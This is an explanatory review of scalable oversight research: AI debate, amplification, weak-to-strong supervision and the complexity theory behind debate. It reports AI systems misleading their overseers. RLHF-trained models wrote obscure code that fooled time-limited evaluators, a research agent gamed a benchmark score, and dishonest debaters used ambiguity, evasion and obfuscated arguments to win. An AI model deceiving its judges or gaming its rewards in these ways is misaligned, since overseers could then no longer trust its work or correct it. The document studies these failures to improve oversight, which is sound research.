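# Debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision: what was promised and what experiments found

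## What scalable oversight is and how its promises can be scored

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot judge reliably without help. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so scores that err in a consistent direction teach the wrong behaviour. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to keep the scores trustworthy once models know more, or reason better, than the people scoring them. Comparing the experiments that followed with the original promises takes some care, because the proposals served different purposes and the claims made for them varied widely in strength.

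The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems, used the term for the problem of training a system when proper evaluation takes too long to do every time. In its example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be rewarded according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so training relies on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The user could still judge the work correctly, given enough time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the term for a harder problem, keeping supervision reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, when extra hours may not help. Experimenters often use the easier problem to imitate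 the harder one, by giving capable people too little time.

### Why training on ratings can fail

A common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the main model to raise its predicted score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the ratings, which saves money. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that machine ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

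*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used short computer programs to measure what happens when raters cannot tell good work from bad. It distinguished whether a program is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic reward that stands in for that person during training. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and they could run the code and write their own tests.

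After the model was trained, the students' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more often correct. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. One pair of faulty solutions to the same problem shows how. The untrained model had put its logic into a small named function, where an evaluator could easily find the mistake, while the trained model wrote tangled nested loops. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the other, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

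The experiment used only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward was also a simulation of human rating, though it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The result is more convincing because the same pattern appeared on reading questions, where the reward models had learned from real human judgments. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, so the harm came from the gap between the rating and the truth.

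These were small programs, but Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could check for safety or for whether it does what was asked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code. There are obstacles besides length. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists bias, missing expert knowledge and limited capacity to think a problem through among the reasons people give wrong answers, even to questions that have right ones.

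Reward hacking is raising the training reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, could close its eyes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that this holds across all possible policies (rules of behaviour, including ones that involve chance) only if one of the two rewards is the same whatever the system does. A training run explores few of those policies, so hacking is not certain, but a designer cannot count on finding an imperfect reward that is immune to it.

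### The proposals and their purposes

In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue over a question before a human judge, with one side's win being the other's loss. The systems would learn by self-play (practice against copies of themselves), as programs had done for Go and chess. The researchers hoped that a debater would expose flaws in its opponent's answer that the judge would otherwise miss.

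*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the current AI system answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train assistants for the easier job of helping them evaluate the system's work. To train a system to write fantasy novels, for instance, they would first train assistants to summarise the plot and check the characters' development. Leike and colleagues regard the scheme as a version of amplification in which the system learns from rewards rather than imitation.

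Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in December 2023. It does not make the supervisor any stronger. A small model labels examples, a much larger model trains on those flawed labels, and the experimenters check whether the larger model outperforms its teacher. If it does, the labels have brought out a capability the larger model already had.

The 2018 schemes were all proposals for training AI. Weak-to-strong training was mainly a research testbed in which the small model stands in for humanity and the large one for a future system beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also tried techniques to improve the results, but described them as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues first tried, is purely a testbed. Researchers pick a task on which the model outperforms ordinary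 people but not experts, have the ordinary people supervise it, and use the experts only to check the outcome.

Researchers can imitate a debate by instructing an existing model to argue for each side, but Bowman and colleagues point out that the full protocol requires training that rewards the two sides for beating each other. A study that only instructs its debaters can show whether judges benefit from reading debates, but not whether such training makes models honest. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies the effects of training directly, measuring reward hacking and the accuracy of the trained model rather than the judge.

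### Judges, baselines and ground truth

The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict decides a debate or supplies the training reward. Judge hacking occurs when a system exploits the judge's errors to earn reward.

Experimenters score judges against the ground truth, an answer that they hide from the judge and have good independent reason to think correct. In the programming study, a solution counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. For the reading questions, the ground truth was the verdict of three to five people who had no time limit. Ground truth is available only where somebody can already work out the answer, so these experiments use tasks that humans can check with enough effort.

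Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and Anthropic, describes a version in which the adviser scores only if the judge picks the assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. The judge can question the adviser but has to spot omissions alone. Both arrangements give the judge a well-informed helper, so the difference between them comes from the opponent. Comparing debate with an unaided judge would mix the effect of opposition with the effect of giving the judge more information.

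### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues introduced a score that puts different experiments on one scale, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

In their experiments, the weak baseline is the small model's accuracy, the method's result is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on ground truth. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the method has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched the small one, 1 means nothing was lost by training on weak labels, and a negative value means the large model did worse than the small one.

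Because PGR is a fraction, it can be high even when the gain in accuracy is tiny. Suppose the weak model already scores 88%, the ceiling is 90% and the method reaches 89.8%. The PGR is 0.9, but accuracy has risen by only 1.8 points. With so small a gap between the weak model and the ceiling, PGR is also sensitive to measurement error, and a one-point error in the method's accuracy would change it by 0.5.

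Published results show the same effect in milder form. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same large model on science questions labeled by each of two teachers. The better teacher produced a higher PGR but a much smaller gain.

| Case | Weak baseline | Method | Ceiling | PGR | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, wide gap | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 0.50 | 15.0 |
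| Invented, narrow gap | 88.0% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Lang and colleagues, weaker teacher (GPT-2) | 64.7% | 83.3% | 93.4% | 0.65 | 18.6 |
| Lang and colleagues, better teacher (Qwen-1.8B) | 83.8% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 0.71 | 6.8 |

So a PGR should be reported with the three accuracies used to calculate it, and it applies only to the models and questions tested. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of Anthropic's 2026 study, reports that a method that reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models gained only half a point on a production model, which was within the noise. Reward hacking can also inflate PGR. In the same study, an AI research agent told to raise the score on mathematics problems ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick whichever answer was most common, and the researchers disqualified the entry.

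### Theorems, hopes and forecasts

Some of the early papers' promises are mathematical. Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class, even when the judge has far more limited computing power. Experiments cannot overturn that proof; they can only show whether real judges and models resemble the ideal ones closely enough for it to be a useful guide. Irving and colleagues themselves called their complexity arguments "analogies only".

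The practical case for debate depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. If the claim is true, they wrote, "we can hope" that honesty is the best strategy for both sides, that training will find that strategy, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers the intuition that the case may also depend on the judges' ability, since debate may help judges above some threshold and amplify the errors of those below it.

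The other 2018 proposals are also conditional. Leike and colleagues assumed that models can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They stressed that success was not guaranteed, and left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow in the training of the next. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "if all goes well" amplification yields a system that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert. That depends on people being able to break real problems into parts, which their experiments did not test because a hand-written program did the splitting. A conditional hope can fail because the condition is false, or because the condition holds and the result does not follow. An experiment that does not establish the condition leaves the hope untested.

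Forecasts are claims about what will happen as AI develops. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as systems and their environments grew more complex. Burns and colleagues expected RLHF, without further work, to scale poorly to models beyond human ability. Trends in present models can make such a forecast more or less likely, but cannot confirm or refute it.

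### Four labels for the record

Four labels are enough to sort these promises against the evidence:

- Met in the tested setting: experimenters created the conditions that the promise named, and the promised result appeared against a fair baseline. The label covers the tasks, models and judges of those experiments and no others.
- Partly met: the result appeared on some tasks or with some judges and not with others, or was clearly smaller than promised.
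- Not met: the conditions were in place and the result failed to appear.
- Untested: nobody has yet created the conditions. Claims about systems that no human can check belong here, however well the method does on easier material.

The labels apply to the claim that a theorem describes real debates, not to the theorem itself. Each promise is judged by the test its authors set. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* aims for judges who are right whenever they are confident, so a protocol could succeed while leaving many questions undecided. PGR has no single pass mark because different promises require different values. Any value above zero meets the hope that a strong model will outperform its weak teacher. Burns and colleagues also hoped that weak supervisors might one day reliably draw out what much stronger models know, and a PGR of 0.5 would fall well short of that.

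## The complexity-theory case for debate

Debate starts from a simple game, which Irving and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. Two AI debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
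5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Once trained, the system can stop at step 2 and answer without a debate. To save human time, a model that predicts human verdicts could judge most of the training debates.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they don't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels confident, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

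Suppose Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation and Bob replies with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, though it would be odd in a conversation. All the possible arguments about the vacation form a huge tree, and a debate follows one path through it. When both debaters are strong, each avoids the paths on which it would lose, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves at Go can still count the score at the end.

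The central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. The first of three further hopes is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play gets close to such an equilibrium and stays there. The third is that the resulting AI is strong enough that developers won't prefer AI trained with no safety measures.

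### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million steps, which a computer can run in an instant. An algorithm that needed 2^100 steps, about 10^30, would take far too long to be practical. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

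NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group, but checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs.

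Irving and colleagues applied these ideas to debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' moves and returns true or false. H alone can settle only problems in P, but with one debater, who tries to make H return true, it can settle problems in NP. The debater supplies a move x, such as the list of 300 names, and H checks it. The answer is yes if H(q, x) is true for some x.

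Adding a second debater lets a debate settle questions of the form "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true," where H is the judge's verdict on question q. Suppose the question is "Is one of the best vacation destinations in Europe?" Alice names a place x, Bob names a place y, and the judge returns true if x is in Europe and at least as good as y. Alice can be sure of winning only if some European destination is at least as good as every alternative. The judge doesn't have to go through the alternatives, because Bob has an incentive to name one that would defeat Alice. If Bob plays perfectly and still loses, no alternative is better than x.

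Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all". The levels with a fixed number of moves make up the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues matched each level to a kind of machine learning:

| Moves | Question the judge can settle | Class | Kind of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | H(q) | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
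| 2 | There is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n (fixed) | n alternating choices | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | Alternating choices whose number grows with the question | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE, in the last row, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer in polynomially many moves.

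A short debate can settle a claim about a very long computation by repeatedly halving the part in dispute. Suppose a computation takes 2^100 steps but uses little memory. Alice states what the memory holds at the end and what it held halfway through. If her final claim is false, at least one half must contain an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The basic game cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could play out every possible debate one after another, reusing the same small memory.

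Nobody has proved that all these classes differ. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but the question was still open in early December 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). If P and NP were equal, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and a fixed number of debate moves would in principle add nothing to what the judge could work out alone.

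Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single all-powerful but untrusted prover. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why debate adds an opponent. Shamir's result requires a mathematically precise problem and fails when the check relies on a black box, such as a person's judgment, but competing provers can overcome this limitation.

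*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have performed, and the other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one wrong step. For a calculation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate the step Bob chose and three to check it. The proof still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists tests with real language models as an open problem.

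### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes lie below some large number. For a smaller example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she divides her count between the two halves of the disputed range, and Bob picks a half in which her count is wrong.

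| Round | Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Half Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different half, but her two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. If she had said six and split it truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

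For numbers up to 100 binary digits long, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number for primality. The debaters must do much more computation, because Bob needs the true counts to know which half is wrong. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, to count the primes in the full range.

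Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" because they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem led them to hope that model capacity and people's ability to train models would limit an AI system before the judge's weakness did. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early follow-up, also calls the link to PSPACE a promising analogy.

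### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an image hidden from the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the judge then decided which digit fitted the pixels better. A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

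The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it before the debates began. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the true labels during the games, and a real debate has no such labels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six and 48.2% when it saw four.

The debaters had no training. Before each move, a tree search simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge to score the outcomes. In one game on an image of a 5, the liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve to suggest a 6, and the honest debater responded by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

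In the main version, the liar had to name a digit before the first move. Another version let the liar adapt, and the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar can adapt | Debate, liar commits first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer in advance raised the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. This fits the reason for penalising Alice's switch to Hawaii, which is that a liar who can change the story in response to each move gives the honest side far more to rebut. Moving second also helped, especially when the liar could adapt. In that version with six pixels, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first.

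The comparison with random pixels favors debate less than it might seem to. In the committed version, the judge had the easier task of choosing between two digits instead of ten, but the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They averaged three runs of the search per lie to reduce noise. Without averaging, the results were slightly lower, at 87.7% and 83.8%.

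A more serious problem is the lack of a consultancy condition, in which one adviser reveals all the pixels. In the debates, a player who saw the whole image and wanted the judge to get it right chose half of the pixels, and that help alone must account for some of the improvement.

Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

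In another version of the game, people played both debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could say anything to the judge, but each could reveal only one pixel. Alice might truthfully say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob might reply that it is a blade of grass. Alice then points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and the argument narrows until one pixel can settle it. The honest player usually won, but these were informal games with no published tally. The researchers usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise notes that a judge could expose a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, so the honest player's success might not carry over to debates with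 an AI that lies fluently.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power, optimal play from both, and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final step.

The first assumption is demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the honest side may have to simulate exponentially many steps to follow its winning strategy, as Bob would in a long debate about primes. If neither side can do that, the theorem does not rule out an advantage for the liar. Debates between people later led researchers to retreat from the PSPACE claim. The MNIST debates could not reveal this problem because the debaters saw the whole image, and the honest one never had to search a vast computation for an error.

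The MNIST experiment also came close to assuming optimal play. The search queried the same judge that the debaters had to persuade, and the game had at most six moves, so the experiment didn't test whether training would find an honest equilibrium. It also couldn't show whether debate produces a weaker system than ordinary training does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* notes that a 2019 follow-up by Kovařík did use debate to train an image classifier.

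The experiment relaxed the assumption of a perfect judge, since the network was often wrong, but people make different mistakes from an image classifier. In an informal debate described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected.

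The MNIST experiment therefore modestly supports the central claim, in a setting where the debaters could not fake evidence. It did not test the hopes about training and strength.

### The failures that the proposal foresaw

Much of the "Reasons to worry" section in Irving and colleagues' paper concerns the judge. People may believe what they want to hear or fail to follow the argument. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The debate could narrow to a single inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might make a statement that looks logical but has a flaw the opponent misses.

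A judge should be able to reward a debater who admits ignorance and defends that admission. Irving and colleagues thought honest ignorance would be fine, while successful lies "could be disastrous". But debate would be useless if debaters could always win by arguing that nobody can know anything. Researchers could notice if debaters did that constantly, but they might miss a case in which a debater should have admitted ignorance and did not.

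Honesty might not be the winning strategy even if the judge is unbiased. Many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, while a debate examines one line of argument. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but this clearly works only when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as addition. Advanced arguments may also rely on methods of reasoning that people do not yet have. A debater using such a method would first have to convince the judge that it is sound, and might fail.

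The halving argument can fail when each step of a simulation involves chance. Alice can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, and Bob has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubted that realistic systems could learn the resulting game, and they left the problem open.

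Other worries concern training. Playing the game might take more capacity than knowing the answer, which would make debaters weaker than rival systems. Training only approximates an equilibrium, and the resulting debaters might mislead the judge even if perfect ones would not. Training could also go in circles. If both debaters become honest, they could forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and one could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed self-play would converge, although it had worked in Go and chess. Individual debates might also fail to settle, with every new statement swinging the judge to the other side. Researchers could at least measure that by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

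A very capable debater might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, or hack the software so that both sides win forever. Short statements make manipulation harder, and the opponent could win by exposing the attempt. But the opponent must be similarly capable, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

The last worry is headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues thought that one apparent remedy, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, would probably make matters worse. The judge cannot independently recognise honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have any reason to expose the other.

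## Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began to test debate with people in all three roles. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued over it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics chose between the two answers. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes the first six months of this work, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes what followed. *Writeup* compares the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect work. If no rules could make honesty the best strategy for a human expert, the researchers expected similar trouble with AI systems that know more physics than anyone.

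Most of the puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer through understanding. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed the answer but nobody on the project could explain it.

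The team first planned to compare judges who had read a debate with judges who had read nothing, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because crowdworkers rushed through the task. Even able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not decide reliably. The team then set a simpler target, that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In theory the honest side has a systematic advantage, so a small statistical edge would not have been enough. From then on they ran debates, looked at how the dishonest side misled judges, and changed the rules in response.

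### Four ways to cheat and the rules against them

The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and the dishonest debater could be evasive. When asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, one pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. The judge could not keep track of which objections still needed an answer. Barnes and colleagues therefore divided debates into rounds. Each debater supports an answer with two to four brief claims and objects to the other's claims. The next round is only about one of the disputed objections, so a debater can no longer change the subject when that objection exposes a weak point. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

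The honest debater had to attack a single claim, but a set of claims can be misleading even if each one is true. In that case, there was no false claim to attack. The fix was a "meta-debate", which let the debaters also argue, in any round, about which answer the claims supported when taken together.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement does not change, or only the ice that remains, whose displacement increases. The debater used the first meaning if the opponent denied that the water would spill, and switched to the second if the opponent denied that the displacement increased. Explaining this trick to a judge within 250 characters rarely worked.

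The researchers responded with cross-examination, an idea from a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy would have no record of which part of the argument was now under attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers devised substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the original statement or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

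The last of these problems was looping. When chance decided which debater chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points by winning, while a dishonest one who keeps questioning a sound argument only loses points.

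They also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the other says 99.99%. The overconfident debater will look better 98% of the time. The new rule would reward accurate probabilities, and debaters would maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination also extended the theory. The halving argument for PSPACE requires a debater to state what a computer's memory holds at the midpoint of a calculation. If the memory is larger than the transcript, a debater can only describe it loosely. A dishonest debater can exploit this by giving an ambiguous description, with some readings that fit the start of the disputed stretch and others that fit the end, but none that fits both. The honest debater then knows that the stretch contains an error but cannot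 say which half it is in.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar for the value of any single bit at any point in the calculation. If the liar has a settled answer for every bit, it has in effect committed to a complete record of the calculation, although nobody has written it out. The honest debater can then halve the dispute as before until one wrong step is left. If the liar has no settled answers, it will give contradictory answers when asked the same question several times. The judge reads only a few bits in either case.

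This expands the class of problems that debate between perfect players can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class for which an exponential-time algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The proof may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano took this to suggest that debate could reward any correct answer supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can understand, even if the whole argument is too long for anyone to read.

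### Arguments that neither debater can check

These results assume that the honest debater can find the flaw, as Bob could in the debate about primes because he knew the true counts. Barnes and colleagues considered a similar counting problem in which both debaters know the true total but can only estimate the counts for smaller ranges. Suppose Alice's total is eight too high. She adds about four to the count for each half, both counts look plausible, and Bob has to guess which half to dispute. Each guess excludes about half of the remaining errors. After 20 rounds, the chance that the disputed range still contains an error is about 8 in 2^20, or one in 130,000. Alice almost always wins, although both debaters know that her total is wrong.

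Barnes and Christiano called this kind of argument obfuscated. It supports a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, and it meets three conditions:

- A small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid.
- It is so long that no simple way of searching it is likely to turn up a faulty step.
- Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

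Judges cannot simply reject arguments like this, because a sound argument can also be long and depend on nearly every step. A dishonest critic can then insist that it contains an error somewhere.

| | Obfuscated argument | Sound argument, dishonest critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
| What the argument's defender tells the judge | A flaw is too unlikely to worry about | A flaw is too unlikely to worry about |
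| What the critic tells the judge | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds by checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

The judge cannot see the first row, and the last row differs only when a check happens to examine a faulty step. The honest debater could get around this problem by convincing the judge that the critic would have found any flaw that existed. But that might not be true, or the debater might know it only from an intuition built up over many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

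Barnes and Christiano looked for other warning signs. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion, but an honest argument may not either, because experts have to construct new arguments for laypeople without the shortcuts they use in their own thinking.

A debater can produce such an argument by repeating one move. Suppose a liar has to defend a false claim F. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first is false. The liar then supports each claim in the same way, using a new undecided statement each time. That gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels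 there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody had published the primes, and finding them was far beyond any known method. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies the number as composite (not prime) and proves that the test is reliable. Such tests work without finding the factors.

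The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The example is neater if the search stops at the square root of RSA-2048, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one of the two claims is then false, and a well-chosen X makes them equally likely to be false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which one was false could keep halving the range and find a factor in about 1,024 rounds. The honest debater can't tell, and can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong because the primality test shows that RSA-2048 is composite. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the proof of the test's reliability must be wrong, but that it is hard to say which.

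Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The critic's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano worried more about ordinary subjects, where the difference is less obvious, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes accepted faulty proofs for years.

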